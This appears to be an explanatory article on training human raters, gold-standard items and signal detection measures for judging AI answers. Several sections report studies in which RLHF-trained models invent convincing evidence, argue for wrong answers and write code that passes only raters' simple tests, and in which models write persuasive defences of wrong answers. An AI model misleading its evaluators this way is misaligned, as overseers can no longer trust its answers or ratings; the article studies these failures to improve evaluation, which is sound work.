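# Rater training, gold-standard items and inoculation against persuasive wrong answers

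## What raters do and how the effect of training is measured

A rater is a person who judges the quality or correctness of an answer, usually for pay. Companies that build AI language models employ many raters, under titles such as annotator, labeller or evaluator, and use their judgments both to measure how good a model is and to train the next one. This assumes that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The assumption is weakest for persuasive wrong answers, which are incorrect answers presented in a way that makes raters likely to accept them. Practice, feedback or advance warning may make raters harder to mislead, but a rise in the number of errors they catch does not by itself show this, because raters who have merely become more suspicious will also catch more errors.

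### From ratings to a training signal

Most commonly, a rater reads a request and two answers to it, then marks which answer is better and by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes five-point scales, which allow a tie, and eight-point scales, which do not. On some interfaces, the rater scores a single answer instead. Raters follow long written instructions that cover many special cases. Under a typical contract, a data supplier delivers their work to the developer in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. A single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars.

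Developers use these preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

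The reward model learns from pairs. If r(chosen) is its score for the answer the rater preferred and r(rejected) its score for the other one, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice. No term in the expression measures whether either answer is correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. If raters regularly prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy correct ones, the reward model will score fluent wrong answers higher, and the last step of training will produce more of them.

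*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and the reward that training maximises. The reward approximates raters' approval, which tracks correctness only as far as raters can check. Strong optimisation therefore produces answers that win approval without being correct, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding responses as a typical result, and Wen and colleagues found that approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

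Developers can do without human raters in some areas. A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and an AI judge costs less than a cent per verdict. But AI judges tend to err in the same direction, while human errors are more random. Lambert reports work in which the best mixture of human and AI judgments sent the difficult cases to people. This leaves raters with the answers that are hardest to check, where good presentation is likely to have the most influence.

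### What makes a wrong answer convincing

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave language models a question and a wrong answer and asked for an explanation that would convince an audience. They call these explanations "adversarially helpful" because they do for a wrong answer what a helpful explanation does for a correct one. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer was "control", but ChatGPT argued for "trouble", described how trouble gets in the way of decisions, and concluded that this option was definitely correct.

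In a second, subtler example, GPT-4 received one sentence about two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and another saying that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first, but GPT-4 had to defend the label "neutral", which means that it neither follows nor conflicts. GPT-4 argued that the second sentence was an accurate but incomplete summary. This reframes the question from whether the second sentence follows from the first to whether it includes every detail. GPT-4 answered the new question correctly, so a rater who checks each statement in the explanation will find little to object to.

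More than nine in ten explanations on problems of this second kind used reframing. On the commonsense questions, 67% to 79% of explanations selected evidence that suited the wrong answer, and 79% to 90% compared the options in a way that favoured it. Inflated confidence appeared in 38% to 78% of explanations, depending on the model and the task, but this was partly because the prompts asked the models to argue that the answer was "definitely correct". Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled the devices for these counts.

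Paid raters scored how convincing each wrong answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5, with and without the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for ChatGPT's. The scores without explanations should not depend on which model wrote the explanation, yet they range from 2.96 to 3.74, a larger difference than any of the gains. It is therefore believable that the explanations made wrong answers more convincing, but the measured size of the effect deserves little weight.

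Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of explanations for right and wrong answers to see which features had the most effect. People who went by the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional warmth were generally less persuasive. Appeals to authority had been rare in the explanations that Ajwani and colleagues studied, at 5% or less, so a training course built around the devices models use most could miss the ones that are most persuasive.

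Employers and researchers have tried three remedies. Training gives raters instruction and practice before they start, sometimes in a calibration session, where they compare their ratings with agreed ones until the two match well enough. Organisers also mix gold items, which are tasks whose correct answers they already know, into ordinary work to find out who is making mistakes, and raters learn from feedback on these items what they got wrong. Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about manipulation and shows them weakened examples before they encounter real attempts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as teaching people to recognise techniques instead of refuting particular claims.

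### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

Suppose that after some training, raters reject 70% of wrong answers where they used to reject 50%. They may have learned to spot errors, started to reject more answers of every kind, or both. Signal detection theory separates the two effects, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. In one of its examples, which is close to rating work, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they have become less ready to call an item faulty. In that case their ability to see faults is unchanged, so improving their eyesight would not help.

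To apply the theory to raters, we treat a wrong answer as the thing to detect. Rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a right answer is a false alarm. H is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects, and F is the share of right answers that the rater rejects.

The theory supposes that every answer strikes the rater as more or less suspect, and that the rater rejects those above some threshold. Wrong answers look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, and persuasive presentation increases the overlap. Discrimination, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations:

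d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations from the middle below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.2) about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. Response bias has its own formula:

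c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The value c is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point between the two groups. The rater leans towards accepting when c is positive and towards rejecting when c is negative.

A hypothetical rater rejects 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones before training. Two possible training courses would each raise the rejection of wrong answers to 70%. Training A would also raise the rejection of right answers to 38%, while training B would leave it at 20%.

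| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy when 90% of answers are right | Accuracy when 25% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 77% | 57.5% |
| After training A | 70% | 38% | 0.83 | −0.11 | 62.8% | 68% |
| After training B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 79% | 72.5% |

The two courses would score the same on a test that contained only wrong answers. The d′ column shows that only training B improved the rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training A just made the rater more suspicious, which moved the rater's threshold but left the overlap unchanged.

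If a model is right 90% of the time, ten of every hundred answers are wrong. After Training A, raters catch two more of those ten but reject about sixteen more correct answers, so the accuracy columns show a fall from 77% to about 63%. Training B raises accuracy only to 79%, because there are few errors to catch. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) makes the same objection to misinformation lessons that make people more sceptical in general, because most people see far more true news than false.

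Experiments often reverse that proportion. Fan and colleagues gave each participant 30 wrong answers out of 40, and Seabrooke and colleagues' headline tests each had six false items and two true ones. The last column shows that training A looks like a success on such a mixture. Percent correct is therefore not very informative without knowing how many of the items were wrong, and even then it combines discrimination with bias.

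The labels need care too. In studies of AI evaluation such as that of Wen and colleagues, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that a rater accepts. In the scheme above that is a miss, with a rate of 1 − H, and anyone who reads it as a false alarm will get the finding backwards. Seabrooke and colleagues use a different coding again, in which a true headline judged true is a hit and a false headline judged true is a false alarm. Their hit rate corresponds to 1 − F and their false-alarm rate to 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), d′ comes out the same under either coding:

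z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F)

The bias c keeps its size and changes its sign.

### Graded ratings and confidence

d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups of answers. Where raters give graded ratings, researchers can instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which does not require equal spreads. They first calculate H and F by counting only the most suspect rating as a rejection, then repeat the calculation, including the next most suspect rating each time. A five-point scale yields four pairs of H and F, and plotting H against F gives the ROC curve. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect performance.

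AUC is the chance that a rater, given one wrong and one right answer, finds the wrong one more suspect. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people without any briefing had a 76% chance of ranking a true claim above a false one. Under the bell-curve assumptions, d′ converts into AUC, and the rater in the example scores about 0.72 before training, 0.72 after training A and 0.83 after training B. Many studies report the simpler difference between the average ratings of true and false items, but according to Seabrooke and colleagues, that difference still mixes discrimination with response bias.

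Short tests create another problem. A rater who rejects all ten of the wrong answers in a set of gold items has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The corrected score is still rough because it is based on so few items.

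"Calibration" has a second meaning when it refers to a rater's confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts a rater gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibration session is meant to bring raters into agreement with a standard, and a rater can pass one and still be far too sure of the remaining mistakes. Calibrated confidence also does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If half the answers in a set are correct, a rater who gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination. It is also hard to get raters to report their confidence honestly. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence in steps from 0% to 100%, but their bonus scheme for the programming task discouraged the middle value, and they advise against treating the results as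 true probabilities.

### How long a gain lasts and how far it reaches

Durability is the share of a training effect that remains after days, weeks or months. Training B raised d′ from 0.84 to 1.37, a gain of 0.53. If the same raters had a d′ of about 1.10 a month later, half the gain would remain. A comparison group without the training must take the same later test, because ordinary practice and fatigue also change raters' performance.

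Transfer means that training has an effect on material it did not include. In near transfer, the new items use a technique the training covered. For example, a rater who has practised on reframed questions shows near transfer by catching reframing in questions they have never seen. If a second test repeats the items of the first, scores may improve because raters remember them, but if it uses new items, those may be easier. Seabrooke and colleagues dealt with this problem using two sets of headlines from an earlier study. That study had given everyone the same set first, whereas they gave about half of their participants one set first and the rest the other.

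Far transfer means catching persuasive techniques that the training didn't cover. A rater who learned about reframing would have to catch an answer that persuades through an invented citation or through accurate but one-sided evidence. This is the harder test, and probably the more important one for raters whose verdicts train a model. Once they reliably reject reframing, it stops earning reward, and further training favours whichever persuasive techniques they still accept.

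## Brief training for people who judge language-model output

Researchers who hire people online to judge machine-generated text usually give them short instructions and no practice. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, suspected that researchers do this because they assume anyone fluent in a language can judge text written in it. They tested that assumption, and then tested whether a few minutes of training would help.

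Their raters had to say whether a person or a language model had written a text, which is a different skill from judging whether an answer is correct. Both people and models write true and false things, so a rater could become very good at identifying authorship without getting better at spotting errors. In both tasks, raters who don't know what to look for judge by how the text reads, which helps little when the text is fluent.

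### Three short trainings compared

Clark and colleagues collected human-written stories, local news articles and recipes, 50 of each. They then generated 50 of each with GPT-2 and another 50 of each with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They cut most texts to a little over 100 words. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read five texts of one kind, placed them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and explained their choices. The raters had all completed more than 1,000 tasks on the site, and clients had accepted over 95% of their work.

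Untrained raters correctly judged whether a human or a machine wrote a text 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, but 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from GPT-3. In the GPT-3 groups, they judged about two thirds of the texts to be human-written, although only half were.

The reasons raters gave help to explain this. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of them and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Some raters took spelling mistakes, formality or clarity as signs of a human author, while others took them as signs of a machine, because they had different beliefs about what machines could do. One rater wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer", which would make a mistake a sign of a machine. Someone who thinks software is tidy and people are careless would take the same mistake as a sign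 of a human. Another rater thought that no machine would understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. Agreement between raters was close to chance.

A further 1,170 raters then did the GPT-3 task after one of three trainings:

- **Instructions** told raters that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
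- **Examples** gave raters three practice texts. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- **Comparison** used the same practice texts, but set each one beside a text from the other source that began with the same prompt. Raters guessed which of the two was the machine's.

The table shows the pay and accuracy that Clark and colleagues report. The last three columns are based on their results averaged across the three kinds of text, assuming half of the texts are machine-written. A hit is a machine-written text that the rater labels as machine-written.

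| Training | Pay | Accuracy | Machine texts called machine-written | Human texts called machine-written | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 |

Raters were equally likely to catch a machine text after training with examples or with comparison. But after the comparison training they also mislabeled ten more human texts in every hundred as machine-written, so that training mostly made them more suspicious. The examples made raters better at telling the two kinds of text apart, although a d′ of 0.27 is still very low.

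Only the examples gave a statistically significant gain over no training, and only when results for stories, news and recipes were pooled. The examples raised accuracy by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose most for stories because the examples corrected a belief that machines cannot be creative.

The examples had a larger effect on what raters paid attention to. Comments about content rose from about 25% to 50% of the total. Raters also became more confident, giving "definitely" verdicts about 65% of the time instead of 50%, while their accuracy rose by only five points. This kind of training could therefore make raters more confident than their improvement justifies.

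Each kind of text had its own training examples, and raters took the test immediately after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects last or transfer from one kind of text to another. Raters also seem unwilling to do much more for this pay. Clark and colleagues tried a fourth training, in which raters rewrote machine texts to sound more human, but fewer than 30% stayed with it and the researchers had to reject more than half of the work. They recommend training with examples for anyone who must use small online tasks, and suggest that longer training of qualified raters may work better.

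### Feedback on every item, and long experience

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in each pair continued the same text, but one was the original and the other came from GPT-4o. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after each choice whether they were right, while the rest saw only their overall result at the end. Nobody received explanations or advice about clues.

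Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who did not. Only the feedback group's accuracy rose as the session went on. This group must have become better at telling machine text from human text, because every pair contained exactly one machine text and becoming more suspicious of all texts could not have raised anyone's score.

Feedback helped partly by weakening a wrong assumption. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, although average confidence was about the same in both groups. Without feedback, people made most errors when they were most confident, and at the top of the confidence scale they did worse than chance.

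All the machine passages came from one model, and the session was short with no later test. The result therefore shows that people can learn to recognise a particular model's habits while someone is correcting them, but not that they would recognise a different model, or the same one a month later. The journal version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, also mentions an earlier study in which immediate feedback brought no improvement.

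Milička and colleagues found no advantage for people who used language models often, but Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a very large one in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine freelancers to label articles of up to 1,000 words, half written by people and half by models. The four who did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about half of the human ones. The five who regularly wrote or edited with models identified 92.7% and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which articles they had got wrong.

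The two findings may not conflict. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose, whereas the five experts worked closely with the models' prose. The articles were also much longer than the Czech passages, so they contained more clues. And the five experts were not a random sample of heavy users. After one rater in the first group did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues looked for four more people with a similar background. All four did well, which suggests that the background matters, but nine people are too few to show how much.

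Russell and colleagues also tested whether the experts' skill carried over to other models and to disguised output. As a group, the experts did about as well on articles from Anthropic's Claude, on paraphrased articles and on articles from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, but some individuals did not. One relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on the Claude batch caught 80% of the machine articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones as machine-written. Another caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, and none when the model had instructions to sound more human. Neither failure showed in the majority vote, but an organiser who relied on a single experienced rater could see accuracy fall sharply when a new model came out.

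Two more recent studies asked people to rate authorship and believability on separate scales. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 judgments from 154 people and found that authorship ratings moved towards "human" early in a session. They interpret this as learning, but it could equally be a change in response bias, and the study had no comparison group. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) has a more useful measure, accuracy, which improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then declined after about 30 as participants increasingly called everything fake. A working rater judges far more than 30 items, so gains seen in a short experiment may not last through an ordinary shift.

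### Practised raters and answers that RLHF had made more convincing

Wen and colleagues asked their raters whether an answer was correct, a question that matters more for training models. They also took more care over their raters than Clark and colleagues could. They compared the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

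The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, including teachers, writers and editors. Each first judged ten practice arguments, which served as gold items. The researchers removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, after removing those who cheated or wrote careless tests.

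For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments for this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they used no reward model. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because they had noticed in a pilot study that raters tested programs with only two or three simple inputs.

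| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that raters accepted, which the study calls the false positive rate, rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so both versions were compared on the same questions. In the first row, raters ended up wrong in 58.5% of their verdicts, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

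The raters tried at least as hard when judging output from after RLHF. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters, between 71% and 90% depending on the table row, made more mistakes after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to see what had changed. On the reading task, the model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, its inventions were more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason to agree. The earlier model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which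 raters noticed easily. After RLHF it argued consistently for the wrong answer, and its remaining flaws were subtle errors about cause and effect. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support its choice, which can mislead a rater who checks that a quotation exists but has no time to read the text around it.

On the programming task, raters usually looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. Programs the model wrote after RLHF had fewer of these mistakes. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. Their tests were simple, the kind the model had learned to pass. One rater judged a program correct with 100% confidence after it passed all four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the full set.

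In this study, practice, a skill check and bonuses together did not protect raters from persuasive wrong answers. There was no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear what the practice contributed. The false positive rates might have been higher without it, or no different. The preparation also combined teaching with selection, and it was meant to familiarise raters with the interface and find the weak ones, so it was a weak test of what a course on persuasive techniques could do.

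### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of standard RLHF. Other researchers, who had planned to build on the work, examined the code and came to doubt this. On the reading task, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

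The model in training saw little of the passage either, because the code cut each story to about 480 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the short versions with the full ones, and it classified nearly nine in ten as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. Training on such stories can still teach a model to sound right, but not to be right more often. On the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

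The critics then repeated one of the three training runs, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with reward and passed 70%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%.

This reverses the original result for that run, but it doesn't identify the cause. When the critics cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose as correctness fell, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made some difference. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would have accepted the repaired model's wrong answers. They accept the general point that training on people's approval can teach a model to mislead.

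Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept the reward models from seeing the full text, to simulate human judges who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They added that cutting long texts short is common in RLHF software, especially where computing power is scarce, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

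The reply is more persuasive about the reward models than about the model in training. Human judges often lack the time to check a source, but a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold the text that contains them from the model being trained. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence about raters, because practised and screened people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, regardless of how those answers were produced.

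Two later experiments with simulated shopping assistants support the broader claim, although neither trained the people who gave the ratings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements) became more frequent. *RLHS* (2025) found, in an experiment with 200 people, that satisfaction with an RLHF-trained assistant dropped significantly once buyers learned how their purchases had turned out.

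### When checking makes raters more confident in a wrong answer

Raters might make fewer mistakes with more than three minutes and access to the internet. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers both. The participants worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, covering surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered from their own knowledge.

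For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

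GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75%. Participants with the research list scored 73% on average, and those without it scored 74%. Research helped a little in that people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But after 20 minutes of trying to verify a wrong answer, participants were still more confident in it, on average, than before they started.

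Participants' explanations show how this happened. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" the answer, so decided it must be correct. Another still did not understand the legal question after researching it, and sided with the AI because it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A long answer makes it worse because it contains many separate claims. A participant who confirms several of them may grow more confident in the conclusion, even if the error is in one they did not check.

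The research list did not solve the problem. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These participants had passed a different kind of screening from Wen and colleagues' participants. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report choosing people who had completed a small version of the task promptly and with commitment, without selecting for accuracy. The experiment does not show whether training would have helped, because the researchers did not teach participants how to look for evidence against an answer or tell them after each verdict whether it had been right.

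A lack of financial incentive does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 a question whatever they answered, and the remaining 39 could earn another $15 for each correct answer. In the first group, people with the research list scored 72%, slightly worse than the 74% scored by people without it. In the second group the gap disappeared, but the instructions had changed along with the pay, so the bonus may not be the reason. Even with the bonus, neither people with the list nor people without it scored higher than 75%, GPT-4's score.

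Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the same questions using only online research, without seeing GPT-4's answers. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the answer first pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the model's score.

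## Hidden questions with known answers in crowd labelling

Wen and colleagues tested their raters on ten arguments with known answers before the work began. Many organisers keep testing during the work by mixing unmarked gold items into the ordinary tasks, so that raters don't know which answers will count towards a score. The practice comes from crowdsourcing, where large numbers of people label pictures, search results or comments for small payments. Airports do something similar when they insert fake weapons into baggage scans. Gold items let an organiser estimate a rater's accuracy without checking all their work, but the estimate only holds for errors like those the gold items test for.

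### Making gold items and mixing them in

Someone has to settle the right answers before raters can be scored. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) collects the advice of more than 30 managers of labelling projects at Bloomberg, a financial data company. In its account, managers prepare an answer key in advance, which takes a lot of time because the items have to be numerous and varied enough to represent the real data. Thomson (2026), which gives advice on collecting human labels to check AI judges, recommends a slower procedure. Raters label the same batch independently, settle their differences as a group and update the guidelines, and a neutral expert breaks any deadlock. The resulting labels are used as the gold standard instead of a majority vote. The batch should be full of varied and difficult cases, not just the ones that are easiest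 to collect.

If the answer key is wrong, raters who answered correctly are marked down and learn the wrong answer. Persuasive wrong answers make such mistakes more likely because they can also mislead the experts who write the key. It therefore helps to have a way to establish the right answer without reading the argument for it. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues used a full set of tests that each program either passed or failed.

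Writing gold items by hand is expensive, so Oleson and colleagues (2011) used a program to insert typical errors into items with known correct answers. Each altered item therefore also had a known answer. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), this increases the supply of gold items without increasing costs. The same approach would suit AI answers. An organiser could take questions with verified answers and have a model argue for a wrong option, as Ajwani and colleagues did. But the method only reproduces errors that somebody has already noticed, and further training of the model may produce others.

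Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold items make up at least 5% of the work. They advise a higher share if raters are inexperienced, or if many items need no label, because inattentive raters can easily go unnoticed in such work. *TAPE* (2022), a test of Russian language understanding, put one gold item on every page. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which labelled the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, used a rate of 2%. At that rate, a rater labels about 500 comments before meeting ten gold items, compared with 200 at 5%. Gold items lose their value if raters have seen them before or can easily recognise them, and AI tools can now answer many of them for raters.

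Organisers use the scores to decide who may start work and, later, who may continue. The Bangladesh project paused raters whose agreement with the gold labels fell too low, retrained them on the relevant kind of ambiguous case, and made them qualify again. It also reviewed the batches they had labelled. Some organisers show raters the right answer immediately after each gold item, so raters learn from the test. Researchers call this "visible gold". Scores can also determine the weight given to a rater's labels and the rater's pay.

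The main alternative is to give each item to several raters and have a manager review the items they disagree on. This needs no answer key, but a persuasive wrong answer may mislead all the raters at once, leaving no disagreement to review. Tseng and colleagues advise managers to check some unanimous items as well.

### What a pass mark shows

Suppose that a qualification test has ten gold items and a pass mark of eight. If a rater judges each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the chance of getting eight, nine or ten right:

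P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

On a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance. If applicants are an equal mixture of the two, about 29% of those who pass will be weaker raters. A longer test separates them much better. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, the weaker rater passes only about 2% of the time and the stronger one almost always.

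Making the test longer doesn't help it detect kinds of error that none of its items contain. A rater might be right on 95% of easy items but on only 40% of persuasive wrong answers. This is plausible, since Wen and colleagues' raters accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers on the reading task after RLHF. The table shows how often such a rater would pass a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. It also shows the pass rate for a second rater who is just as good on easy items but right on 80% of persuasive wrong answers.

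| Items in the test | Rater who is right on 40% of persuasive wrong answers | Rater who is right on 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 99% | 99% |
| 8 easy, 2 persuasive | 85% | 96% |
| 5 easy, 5 persuasive | 26% | 89% |
| 10 persuasive | 1% | 68% |

Easy items don't reveal the difference between the two raters, whether the test has ten of them or 100. Gold items only show whether a rater makes the kinds of error they test for. Adding two items with persuasive wrong answers helps little, because a rater can get both wrong and still pass. An organiser would do better to score these items separately, with their own pass mark.

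The last row has a different weakness. A rater who rejects everything would get full marks on a test with only wrong answers, so the test also needs right answers that are just as persuasive. It is less clear how many it needs. Tseng and colleagues want gold items to represent the real data, but if a model is right 90% of the time, a representative set of ten contains only one wrong answer, and a rater who accepts everything scores nine. If the set has eight wrong answers and two right ones, a rater who rejects everything scores eight and passes. With five of each, a rater who accepts everything and one who rejects everything both score five and fail. Larger sets can keep the real proportions if the organiser scores right and wrong answers separately, as with hit and false-alarm rates.

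Le and colleagues (2010) found that the mix of correct answers among the gold items also affects the labels raters give later. Their raters sorted search results into categories of relevance. After passing a training phase, they saw one visible gold item for every four ordinary questions, and the organisers warned and eventually blocked those whose accuracy was too low. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that both individual precision and the accuracy of majority votes were highest when the gold items were spread evenly over the possible answers. Raters probably learn from the gold items how often to expect each answer, and carry that expectation into the rest of the work. If so, a course that showed raters only persuasive wrong answers would shift their response bias towards rejection, whether or not it improved their discrimination.

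### How many gold items to use, and how to weight the labels

Hettiachchi and colleagues quote a rule of thumb for the number of gold items, taken from research on estimation tasks such as guessing a product's price. When an organiser judges raters by gold items alone, the number of gold items should be about the square root of the number of labels each rater provides. A rater who labels 100 items would get ten gold items (10%), and one who labels 2,500 would get 50 (2%).

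The share can fall because each additional gold item adds less information than the last but still takes time the rater could have spent on new data. If a rater's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n gold items (its typical distance from the true value) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rater who is right 80% of the time, it is about 13 percentage points with 10 items, 9 with 20 and 6 with 50.

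These figures apply to each kind of error separately. If an organiser uses 20 gold items and a fifth of them are persuasive wrong answers, the estimate of a rater's accuracy on those is based on only four items and has a standard error of 20 points. To measure how well raters handle persuasive answers, the organiser has to count only those items.

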